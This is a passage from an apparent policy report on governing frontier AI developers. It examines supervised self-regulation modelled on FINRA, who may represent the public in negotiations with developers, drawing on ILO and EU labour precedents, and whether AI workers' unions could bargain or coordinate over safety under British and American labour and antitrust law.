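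In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a weaker duty that would require developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof, and government auditors could test models. According to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the negotiators were also debating whether the government could block a dangerous release, a decision the developer could challenge in court. President Trump suggested that existing laws were enough, so the proposal was unlikely to become law even if Congress passed it.

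A duty of care would not by itself permit developers to agree on a common pace. It would also leave officials and judges to decide what precautions are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. Congress could instead let the industry write detailed rules under a government agency's supervision.

### How a supervised self-regulatory body works

American finance has used this arrangement since the 1930s. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Thomas wants Congress to create a similar body for frontier AI by giving legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Every major American frontier developer except Musk's had joined the Forum by April 2026.

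| | Finance | Thomas's proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Every brokerage firm, more than 3,000 in all | Developers above set levels of computation, revenue or research spending, perhaps a dozen |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA | The Frontier Model Forum |
| Who approves them | The SEC, after public comment; minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them | A new federal agency, with a similar fast track for minor changes |
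| Who enforces them | FINRA inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel them; firms can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court | The Forum could fine developers, suspend models or ban a developer; the agency would have the final say |
| Who pays | The industry, through fees | Developers, through fees |

Suppose a new model scores above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under Thomas's proposal, the developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to make the model safer or not release it. If the developer released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency might be able to sue if the Forum did nothing.

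This would address the antitrust problem, because Congress would have authorised the cooperation and a public agency would control it. It would also reduce the fear of careless rivals, since every frontier developer would have to join. Developers could lend staff to the committees that write technical rules, and the Forum could pay market wages, which governments often cannot.

### How much power Congress can give a private body

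The Constitution limits how far Congress can let private companies govern their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set working conditions for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a new coal law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, because a government commission set prices and the industry's boards could only propose them.

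The agency therefore needs real power over the rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that a private authority for horse-racing safety had too much power, because the FTC could reject its rules only if they conflicted with the statute. Congress responded by letting the FTC change the rules itself. This is why Thomas's agency would have the final say over rules and penalties.

The proposal is most vulnerable to legal challenge where it lets the Forum act quickly. In November 2024 another appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. If the Forum suspended a developer's main product before the agency reviewed the case, the developer could make a similar argument. Congress could let the agency order emergency suspensions itself, but then the agency would need enough experts to judge the danger quickly.

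### Could a dozen members capture it?

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it regulates instead of the public, as has happened in finance. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police them. The SEC later required more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

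An AI body might be easier to capture because it would have only about a dozen members, all rich and politically powerful. Under Thomas's plan, each would have a seat on the board. With 12 company seats, the board would need at least 13 independent directors for the independents to hold a majority. Even then, the companies could win a vote by staying together and persuading one independent director. The independent directors would also rely on the companies for much of their information.

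Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, and that developers already influence policy through private lobbying. A formal body would at least have to publish its proposals and hear objections. Thomas also recommends strong protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. The SEC has repeatedly concluded that the advantages of self-regulation outweigh its weaknesses.

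Finance improved its oversight by learning from scandals. FINRA created an office for whistleblowers only after Bernie Madoff's fraud. Thomas argues that AI could cause irreversible harm, so an AI body might not get the chance to learn from its worst mistake. Its safeguards would therefore have to work from the start.

### Ball's alternative of competing private regulators

In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that the government license several private regulators and let developers choose whether to join one. A developer that met its regulator's standards would gain protection from certain lawsuits over harm that other people cause with its models. The government would check the regulators and could withdraw a regulator's licence if it was too lenient.

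According to Thomas, if a regulator loses its licence because of one member's safety failure, all its other members lose their legal protection too. This threat is supposed to give careful developers a reason to avoid regulators that accept careless ones. Competition between regulators could also produce better methods, and companies would find it harder to capture the whole system than a single body. Because membership is voluntary, Ball's plan also raises fewer constitutional problems.

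However, a developer that thinks it can win the race may prefer to stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. There may also be too few frontier developers for the government to make a believable threat to remove protection from a regulator's members. If 12 developers split evenly among three regulators, the government would have to strip four of them of protection to punish one regulator, and three of the four might have done nothing wrong. Thomas suggests a minimum number of members for each regulator, but thinks this would turn it into something close to a self-regulatory body without the same public oversight.

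Ball's plan would not automatically make a joint pause legal either. A private regulator that told all its members to stop work would look much like the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Protection from lawsuits over misuse would not stop subscribers from suing under antitrust law, so Congress would still have to decide whether the regulator could order a pause.

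## Who can speak for the public in a negotiation?

A developer's directors can sign a contract for the company, and a legislature can pass a law for everyone in its territory, but no organisation can commit the public to an agreement. Suppose a developer agrees with a consumer group to admit outside auditors every year, and the group promises in return to stop campaigning for a stricter law. If another group starts the same campaign a month later, the developer has agreed to the audits but still faces the campaign, and it will offer less to the next group that asks. Governments have a similar worry, because voters may reject a compromise that a campaign group accepted in their name.

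Labour negotiators met this problem a century ago, and courts have since had to decide which organisations count.

### The Dutch workers' delegate

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which the Treaty of Versailles created in 1919, seats delegates of workers and employers alongside those of governments. Each government must choose the worker and employer delegates in agreement with its country's "most representative" organisations of workers and employers. The treaty did not define "most representative".

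The Netherlands sent a delegate from its largest union federation to the first two conferences. In 1921 the labour minister instead chose Jos Serrarens of the Christian unions, whom three smaller federations had agreed on. The largest federation protested, and the new Permanent Court of International Justice addressed the dispute in its first advisory opinion. According to the United Nations' *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* (2012), the three federations together had more members than the largest one.

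In July 1922 the Court found that the minister had acted properly. It considered numbers important but not the only test. *The concept of representativeness at national, international and European level* (Kerckhofs, Welz and colleagues, 2016) quotes the Court's example of a country with one organisation of 110,000 workers and five of 100,000 each. If the largest could insist on its own candidate, 110,000 workers would dictate to 500,000. A government therefore had to try for an agreement with all the most representative organisations. If that failed, it could settle for an agreement with those that together included most of the country's organised workers.

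A government could use the same method to pick civil society's negotiators on AI, but the result would be weaker evidence that they represent the public. The Court counted only workers who had joined a union. Few people belong to any organisation that works on AI, so groups with a majority of those members might still speak for a very small share of the population.

Later ILO experts worried more that governments would pick favourites, and they now require selection criteria to be objective, precise and fixed in advance. The Council of Europe's committee on social rights also wants the criteria written into law and open to court review, and it objects to any that automatically exclude small or new unions. A minister who invited a friendly AI group and justified the choice only afterwards would fail both standards.

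### Small businesses and parental leave

In the European Union, federations of employers and unions can negotiate agreements that governments then turn into law. Governments had debated parental leave for more than ten years before a British veto stopped them, according to ETUC's *Framework agreement on parental leave*. Three federations then reached a deal between July and November 1995, with UNICE representing private employers, CEEP public employers and ETUC the unions. The agreement became a directive, a law that member states must carry out, in June 1996.

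UEAPME, a federation of small businesses, had no part in the talks. It asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the directive and lost in June 1998. According to European Voice (1998), UEAPME said it represented more than 9 million businesses with over 30 million employees.

The judgment matters because the court had to explain how private organisations could help make law. Thompsons' *EU social dialogue* sets out the court's reasoning. EU laws normally get their democratic legitimacy from the European Parliament, which had no role in this procedure, so the people had to take part through the organisations that signed the agreement. The European Commission and the governments had to check that the signatories, taken together, were "sufficiently representative" for the agreement's content. But no organisation had a general right to a place in the talks.

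The size of UEAPME's membership was not decisive, because UNICE also had small businesses as members and the agreement concerned employers of every size. The court did consider CEEP's participation important, because without it nobody would have represented public-sector employers. On this reasoning, a deal on frontier AI could be valid without a large consumer group if another signatory represented the same people. It would be harder to defend if it restricted open models and nobody at the talks represented the people who build and use them.

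UEAPME appealed but later withdrew. In December 1998 it signed a cooperation agreement with UNICE, which had kept it out of the negotiations with the unions. UNICE promised to consult UEAPME and let the small businesses' representatives attend.

Even recognised representatives may be unable to turn an agreement into law. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the European Commission's refusal to propose legislation implementing an agreement between public-sector employers and unions.

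### What the tests measure

National rules vary widely, but most are based on some mix of membership, independence, a mandate and the ability to deliver on an agreement. AI campaign groups would find it hard to show any of these.

| Quality | How labour systems test for it | What an AI campaign group can usually show |
|---|---|---|
| Members | French unions need 10% of the votes in workplace elections; Czech union confederations need 150,000 members to join national talks | Donors, subscribers or readers, who seldom elect its leaders |
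| Independence | Voluntary membership, and finances that employers and the state do not control | A list of funders, often a short one |
| Mandate | Members instruct the organisation to negotiate for them | A decision by its own board or staff |
| Ability to deliver | The organisation can sign agreements that its members must follow | It can drop its own lawsuit or campaign, but not anyone else's |

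Kerckhofs and colleagues quote a similar view from the ILO, that unions and employers' organisations differ from other civil society groups because they get their legitimacy from the members they represent. But this advantage can shrink as membership falls. In the Netherlands, union membership fell from around 40% of employees to just below 13% in the thirty years to 2021, and Eurofound's *Working life country profile for The Netherlands* describes a debate over whether the unions still represent the workforce. If a union that represents one worker in eight can negotiate for a whole industry, low membership alone is a weak reason to exclude an AI group. The group's lack of a mandate is a stronger reason, since even the smallest Dutch union has members who can tell it what to accept.

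### A public interest group as a third party

A group might also deserve a seat because it can stop the other two sides from getting too friendly. The economist and lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made this argument in *Tripartism* (1991).

They start from a dilemma. Regulation works better when inspectors and companies cooperate, because a company that trusts its inspector reports problems early. But the long relationships that build trust also make it easier for the company to capture the inspector. A government can rotate its staff or limit their discretion, but then it loses the cooperation too. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the relationship and add a public interest group with three powers:

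1. The group receives the information the regulator has, so it can notice a favour.
2. It has a seat when the regulator and the company negotiate, so it can object before they settle.
3. It can prosecute the company itself if the regulator lets a breach pass.

A company gains little by capturing the regulator if a public interest group can still take the company to court. It would have to capture the group as well. To guard against that, Ayres and Braithwaite propose that a rival group be able to contest the group's seat in the negotiation if the group becomes too lenient.

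The threat of taking part can be enough to keep a public interest group informed. In the early 1980s, an Australian federation of consumer groups had the resources to sit on only about 50 committees that wrote product standards. It declined other invitations "for the time being" and asked for the drafts and minutes. The standards body kept the federation informed because it expected trouble if the federation later found out that something had been withheld.

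Oddly, a little capture can also be good in their model. Let α be the weight, from 0 to 1, that a regulator gives to the company's interests instead of its own goals. For illustration, suppose each side gets 4 points when the company complies in good faith and the regulator is flexible, and 2 when the company evades and the regulator punishes it. If one side exploits the other's cooperation, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

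A regulator deciding whether to be harsh with a company that complies gains

(1 − α) × 5 + α × 0 − 4 = 1 − 5α.

A regulator deciding whether to punish a company that evades gains

2 − [(1 − α) × 0 + α × 5] = 2 − 5α.

When α is 0, the regulator is harsh to everyone, and the company has no reason to comply in good faith. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the regulator is flexible with companies that comply but still punishes those that evade. Above 0.4, it tolerates evasion too. A public interest group helps by punishing evasion when the regulator no longer will. The choice of group matters as much as its powers, because a group that also prosecuted companies acting in good faith would leave them with 0 points for complying and 2 for evading, and cooperation would collapse.

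Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, add that governments should never hand over such powers wholesale or without conditions. They describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical and ask others to find out where it works. A critic replied in *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. *Empowering Stakeholders* finds that this kind of collaboration needs local issues, groups willing to cooperate, and a way for mainstream groups to exclude fringe ones. Frontier AI is far from a local issue, and mainstream groups that can exclude others can also use that power to protect their own seats from the rivals who are supposed to keep them honest.

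### Secret evidence and few funders

No American state gives a public interest group the three powers over frontier AI. Even in Illinois, officials see only a redacted audit report and private citizens cannot sue. A legislature could change both rules, but it would still have to decide who may read the results of tests of how well a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

Officials could give security clearance to two or three people from the group that holds the seat. Those people could judge the evidence, but they could not explain their judgement to their supporters. Rival groups would know that the seat-holder had accepted a release, but not whether the evidence justified it, so they would have little basis for contesting the seat. Clearing a second group to review past decisions every few years would help, but it would also give more people access to dangerous information.

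Evaluators' funding is the other difficulty. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative alleges that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that grant-maker now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A tie through a grant-maker is weak evidence of bias, but a direct payment of that size is a much clearer conflict of interest. In any case, an evaluator's job is to find out what a model does, and technical skill does not qualify anyone to decide how much danger the public should accept.

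Developers' money also funds work on civil society's role. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report on making AI rules fit together, includes a roadmap for civil society groups. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, paid for it, and two of the report's ten advisers worked at Microsoft. The report discloses both facts and states that its findings are its authors' own. Disclosure lets readers be careful, but it doesn't help a group that would have to close if it lost one funder. A rule for groups with seats in the negotiation might therefore set separate caps on the share of income from developers and their foundations and the share from any single donor.

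### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

In January 2026 the developer OpenAI and the civil society group Common Sense Media negotiated safety rules for children using chatbots, though not for catastrophic risk. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for families, had co-sponsored a California bill on chatbots and children in 2025. Lobbyists for OpenAI and industry groups opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

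California lets citizens propose laws directly to voters, so Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that went further than the bill. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* lists independent safety audits and a ban on internet-enabled devices in schools among the additions. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI responded with its own measure, which largely repeated existing law. Under the terms of both measures, the one with more votes would prevail. Both sides had a reason to negotiate because each faced an expensive campaign that it might lose.

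On January 9 they announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require companies to estimate users' ages, give parents controls, and prevent chatbots from simulating romance with children or making them emotionally dependent. Independent auditors would look for risks to children and report them to the state's attorney general, who could investigate and seek penalties. Common Sense Media (2026) wrote the text and called the measure the strongest of its kind in the country.

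OpenAI gave up its rival measure and accepted audits. It also planned to contribute at least $10 million, according to a report carried by MEXC that cites two people familiar with the arrangement. In return, Common Sense Media dropped the ban on phones in schools and a clause that would have let parents and children sue AI companies. Dropping the clause mattered more than dropping the ban, because it left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.

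Other groups that work on technology and children had not agreed to that trade. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, which have both sponsored AI laws, wrote to legislators that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability, LAist reported. They objected mainly to its contents, but they were also outside the deal and had few ways left to change it other than writing to legislators.

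Common Sense Media does poorly on the labour tests. It says its ratings and research reach more than 150 million users, but this audience did not instruct it to trade away the right to sue. Its independence is also questionable because a developer pays for the joint campaign. In April 2026 OpenAI was still the only funder of the committee that promoted the cause, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. But Common Sense Media could deliver something OpenAI wanted, because only it could withdraw its measure, and that power got it more than its large audience had got from the governor.

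The agreement did not itself make law. Common Sense Media said it would seek protections through the legislature or from voters in November, so legislators or voters would still have to adopt the terms. That requirement is a real but partial safeguard against a bad deal. With two measures, voters could have chosen between a strict version and a mild one, but after the merger they could at most accept or reject the compromise. The measure would also have amended the state constitution, which later legislators normally cannot change without another public vote. The deal would therefore be more likely to last, as OpenAI would want, but any mistake in it would be harder for the groups left out to correct.

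### Other ways to fill the seat

A legislature could reserve seats by statute, for example one each for consumers, workers and independent safety researchers. Developers could not then choose their own critics, or stop inviting one who became difficult. Someone would still have to pick the organisations. In 1988 ILO experts criticised Belgium because its law gave no criteria for admission to the National Labour Council, and asked for detailed criteria to prevent bias. An AI statute would also need detailed criteria, along with fixed terms and a right for rejected groups to go to court, so that each new government could not fill the seats with its allies.

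Elections would give representatives their own mandate. Labour systems can hold elections because workers share a workplace. In the Italian public sector, a union can join national negotiations if its share of members and its share of votes average at least 5%, so a union with 4% of the members and 8% of the votes qualifies with 6%. People affected by AI have no common workplace, but Ayres and Braithwaite discuss two other ways to choose who represents the public. Political parties could state in their election programmes which groups they would recognise, or the state could give every citizen a voucher to assign to a group and seat the groups that collected the most.

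Vouchers would also make groups less dependent on rich donors. If a state gave 20 million adults a $5 voucher each year and one in ten used it, the groups would share $10 million a year, the same sum that OpenAI pledged in California. But famous organisations would probably collect most of the money, whether or not they understood frontier AI, and developers could advertise for the groups they preferred.

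A panel of randomly selected citizens avoids campaigning. In Ireland, 99 such citizens, chaired by a judge, spent several weekends studying the country's constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended removing it, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. A developer would struggle to cultivate the members of such a panel in advance, since nobody knows who they will be. The organisers have more influence because they choose the question and the experts who give evidence.

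Citizens' panels are better suited to questions of value, such as how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk, than to months of bargaining over an auditor's access. They also disband when they finish, so no panel remains to object if the government ignores its proposals. In France, 150 citizens drew up climate proposals that President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter", and the government later weakened or dropped many of them. The Irish panel had more effect, partly because its proposal went to the voters.

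Voters can remove legislators but not developers or civil society groups, which is a reason to leave decisions to legislators. The European Parliament made this argument in 2001, when it called organised civil society important but "inevitably sectoral" and said consultation could improve a draft law but never replace a legislature's decision. This is a strong objection to giving any private group a veto over safety rules. It is a weaker objection to giving one a seat in the negotiations, information or the right to sue, because legislators would grant those powers and could take them back.

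Legislators also have limits as representatives. California's legislature passed the 2025 chatbot bill, but the governor vetoed it. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reported that a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic thanked him for the veto. In addition, most people who would suffer from a catastrophic AI failure cannot vote in the state where the developer is based.

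These methods can be combined. A statute could give several groups seats in the negotiation, require them to publish their reasons for accepting a text, and leave the final decision to the legislature. The groups would have to show, as in the UEAPME case, that every major category of affected people was represented, but they would not have to make commitments on behalf of the whole public. A later legislature could still reopen the deal, so a developer would have reason to want its harshest credible critics among the signatories.

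## Can AI workers bargain over safety?

Unlike most campaign groups, a union can show that its members authorised it to negotiate, because they vote on its demands. At an AI developer, those members also do work that the company can't easily replace. But British and American labour law obliges employers to bargain mainly about the workers' own jobs, so a developer can usually refuse to discuss which models it builds or when it releases them.

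### A petition from inside the companies

Staff can speak together without a union. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control it, because companies were close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

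The signatories disagreed about what should come next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports stronger doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response to a crisis.

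Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. Their names made the statement harder to ignore, but signing was easy because the statement demanded nothing of their companies. Two months earlier, staff at Google DeepMind in London had made demands that their employer had to accept or refuse.

### The Google DeepMind union drive

In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a promise not to use AI for purposes such as weapons and surveillance. *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026) traces the union drive at Google DeepMind to that decision. In April 2026 the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", and about 600 of Google's American employees reportedly signed a protest letter.

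In early May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as entitled to bargain for a group of its workers. CWU members at DeepMind had voted 98% in favour of the request, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind's wider workforce had not voted, so the figure is little guide to support among colleagues outside the union.

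Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the staff's demands:

- Google should stop Israel and the US military from using its AI.
- It should restore the promise on weapons and surveillance.
- It should create an independent ethics oversight body.
- It should let individual employees refuse projects on moral grounds.

The first two address what people do with AI, not the risk of losing control of it. The other two could address either problem. An employee with a right of refusal might decline to work on a missile system or on a model that had failed a safety test.

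In a letter of May 19, DeepMind's leaders declined to recognise the unions but offered talks through Acas, a public mediation body, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). DeepMind sent human resources staff but no senior leaders to the first meeting, on July 1, which John Chadfield of the CWU called "a time-wasting exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson told Khalili that the right people had attended and that the first step was to define whom the unions wanted to represent. In a letter read out at the meeting, employees alleged that the company had shut down or altered internal chat spaces to suppress dissent.

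On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides union recognition disputes in Britain. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) says they want to represent about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. The company replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) puts the group at 1,200 and reports that the vote had not yet taken place on December 1.

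According to the British government's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, at least 10% of the group (120 people out of 1,200) must belong to the unions before the committee can accept their application. If most of the group have joined, the committee can normally grant recognition without a ballot. Otherwise the unions need a majority of those who vote, so if 700 people vote, 351 can win it. If the unions lose, they must wait three years to apply again for the same group. If AI is advancing as fast as Amodei says, a second application could come too late to matter.

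AI workers could well lose a vote on union recognition. In November 2026 staff at the video game company Rockstar voted 1,163 to 381 against a recognition deal, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to GamesRadar+'s *Following GTA 6 release, Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*. The union Prospect has taken a slower route at Google. It won an agreement that lets it talk to the company's UK employees, reports Kelly (2026) in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. The agreement allows Prospect to recruit members but not to bargain for them.

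### What British recognition leaves out

Even if the unions win the ballot, Google will not have to discuss its military contracts with them. Under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, compulsory recognition covers negotiations about "pay, hours and holidays", plus any other matters both sides agree to include. DeepMind's management already relies on this limit, according to Steinhorn. The unions formally accept it, since Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for recognition on the same three subjects. All four of the staff's demands therefore need the company's consent.

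Recognition would still give the unions something to trade. If the two sides can't agree on how to negotiate, the committee can impose a procedure, and a company that defies a court order to follow it is in contempt. Google would have to negotiate over pay, though it would not have to agree to anything. The unions could then offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return for a right to refuse certain projects. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally enforceable unless it is in writing and states that it is enforceable, so staff would be safer with the right written into their employment contracts.

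AI workers could also strike. A DeepMind employee told The National that staff would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Google's Gemini models. British law protects strikes over matters such as pay, duties and working conditions, but not over an employer's politics. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union planned to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa under apartheid, and the Court of Appeal ruled against it. Lord Denning suggested that the union could instead have demanded a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. A judge in the House of Lords later doubted that unions could turn a political dispute into an employment dispute that way. A strike by DeepMind's staff for a right to refuse military work would therefore be legally safer than one to end military contracts, though still risky.

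### What American law protects

American workers have some protection even without a recognised union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities", which usually means two or more employees acting together over their conditions at work. If two engineers together ask for a safer way to report dangerous models, their employer cannot legally fire them for asking.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that AI workers should bargain over safety. Many safety issues, such as whistleblower protection and safety team staffing, are also workplace issues. Researchers also have an ordinary employment reason to bargain over automation, since they will lose their jobs if AI systems take over AI research. But Alexander concedes that staff probably couldn't claim protection by arguing that the end of the world would worsen their working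 conditions, because the law requires a harm that falls especially on the workplace.

Employees can still stop work over other safety issues, but the company may then fire them. Even when they hold a protected strike over working conditions, the company may hire permanent replacements. Alexander thinks neither threat matters much, because top researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable. That may be true of a few dozen researchers, but a junior engineer or a contractor who tests models would have much more to fear.

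American workers generally need a union with majority support to make their employer bargain. The employer must then negotiate in good faith over wages, hours and other terms of employment, but need not reach an agreement. Since *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), either side may raise optional subjects but may not make a deal conditional on them. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company did not have to bargain over its decision to close part of its business, only over the effects on its workers. A court would probably treat the decision to release a model similarly.

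| Demand | Must a British employer bargain? | Must an American employer bargain with a majority union? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for safety staff on call at night | Yes | Yes |
| Right to refuse a project without punishment | Only if it agrees to | Probably, because it concerns duties and discipline |
| Terms for researchers whom AI replaces | Redundancy pay, probably; other terms only if it agrees to | Yes, on the effects; less clearly on the decision to automate |
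| Outside audit before each release | Only if it agrees to | Probably not |
| End to a military contract | Only if it agrees to | Probably not |

The American act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others for the employer, and courts exclude managers who set company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court treated a university's professors as managers because they largely decided what it taught and whom it admitted. A researcher who leads a team could lose protection as a supervisor, and one who chooses what the company trains next could lose it as a manager. The people who know most about a dangerous project may therefore be the easiest to fire for organising against it.

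Google's American staff have had a union, the Alphabet Workers Union, since 2021. Khalili reports that Alphabet does not recognise it for bargaining, though the union has negotiated agreements for some of Google's contractors.

### Could two unions agree on what their employers cannot?

Developers that jointly promise to slow down may break antitrust law. Alexander suggests that their employees could make the agreement instead, because American law gives unions more freedom to cooperate than it gives competing companies.

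Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gives the example of looped transformers, a model design that is harder for humans to monitor. Suppose OpenAI orders its researchers to build one, and Sam Altman says Anthropic will do it first if they refuse. OpenAI's employees could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If they said yes, both groups could refuse together, and neither company would have to fear the other racing ahead. Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build it, so Alexander expects the agreement to matter mainly as a standard for the rest of the industry or a starting point for governments.

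The legal argument relies on the labour exemption from antitrust law. Congress declared in the Clayton Act (1914) that human labour is not a commodity, and a later law restricted court orders against strikes. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court read these laws together to protect a union from antitrust claims as long as the union acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. Courts also protect some agreements between unions and employers, because collective bargaining would otherwise be impossible.

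*Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945) set a limit on the exemption. An electricians' union in New York got local contractors to buy equipment only from local manufacturers that employed its members. The manufacturers agreed to sell in the city only to contractors that also employed its members. Outside manufacturers lost the New York market, and prices rose. The Supreme Court accepted that the union could have pursued its goals alone, but held that it lost the exemption by helping businesses shut out their competitors.

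*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) is even closer to Alexander's idea. A small coal company alleged that the miners' union had agreed with large companies to impose their wage scale on the whole industry, including small companies that could not afford it. The Court said that a union may decide on its own to seek the same wages from every employer, but it loses its antitrust exemption if it promises one group of employers that it will impose those terms on another.

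Under these rulings, the legal risk depends on how far the companies take part:

1. If the two groups of employees talk to each other and each decides to refuse the work, they have the best claim to protection. They would still need to show that their dispute concerns their employment, which is difficult for a dispute over model design.
2. If OpenAI signs a contract with its union promising not to build looped transformers, the company is now a party, and the contract limits its products as well as its staff's work.
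3. If OpenAI signs only because the union promises to impose the same limit on Anthropic, the deal looks like the one alleged in *Pennington*.
4. If Altman and Amodei quietly encourage both unions, a court could treat the plan as an agreement between competitors, as in *Allen Bradley*.

Alexander recommends organising even at companies that already take safety seriously, because a union could give willing executives a way to slow down. But the proposal is most useful to those executives in the third and fourth cases, where its legal protection is weakest. Alexander acknowledges that the example may be on the edge of legality, especially if it looks like a "nod-and-wink deal" between the two chief executives. Alexander would welcome borderline cases anyway, expecting good publicity, weak sanctions, and court proceedings that might not finish before human-level AI arrives. Employees might disagree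 if the company fired or sued them in the meantime.

A narrower agreement could survive an antitrust challenge. On the day it decided *Pennington*, the Supreme Court also upheld a Chicago butchers' contract that stopped shops from selling fresh meat at night (*Local 189 v. Jewel Tea*, 1965). The rule gave customers fewer hours to buy meat, but it was closely tied to the butchers' own working hours. AI workers might similarly win a clause that forbids releasing a model while the staff who monitor it are off duty. Such a clause would have prevented few disasters so far, but it would be easier to defend than a ban on a type of model.

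### What a contract clause could look like

The Writers Guild of America won rules on AI from the Hollywood studios in 2023, after a strike of almost five months. A studio may not require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. The studios also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss how they use AI or plan to. If a studio breaks the contract, the guild can take it to arbitration.

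The rules are therefore enforceable, but they mostly protect writers in their own work and do not stop a studio from using AI elsewhere. A similar clause for AI researchers might read: "The company shall give staff the results of a model's dangerous-capability tests before assigning them to train it further, and shall not punish anyone who declines the work." An arbitrator could check compliance with both parts from documents. The company could still train the model, but only with staff who were willing to do the work after reading the results.

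Alexander also wants unions to enforce promises that developers have already made, such as the September promises to admit outside evaluators. A union could demand that a company admit the evaluators by a certain date and protest publicly if it did not. This might appeal even to executives, because outsiders have little reason to believe a company's promise when nobody inside can make the company keep it.

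### Would workers use their power for safety?

Many AI workers own shares in their employer. A researcher with $4 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a delayed release cut the share price by 5%. Steinhorn says stock options are also one reason technology workers seldom unionise, citing official American unionisation rates of 3.7% in computer and mathematical jobs and 10% across other industries. DeepMind's organisers want Google to give up paying customers, which shows that some employees will campaign against their financial interest. But a union needs a majority, and colleagues who own more shares or have fewer objections can also vote.

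Employees may also mean different things by safety. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes Sofia Liguori, who helped organise the London drive before resigning in October. Liguori thinks attention to "rogue" models lets leaders avoid blame for their current choices, such as selling AI to armies without red lines. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American AI workers seemed more worried about human extinction than about military contracts. Two unions with these different priorities might struggle to agree on what to strike over.

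A union's first duty is to its members, so it could reasonably drop a demand for an outside audit in return for a promise of no layoffs. People outside the company would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe but would have no vote on that deal. By the tests that labour systems use, AI workers have a good claim to represent their colleagues. They could bring knowledge that consumer groups lack, but they could not replace those groups in a negotiation.

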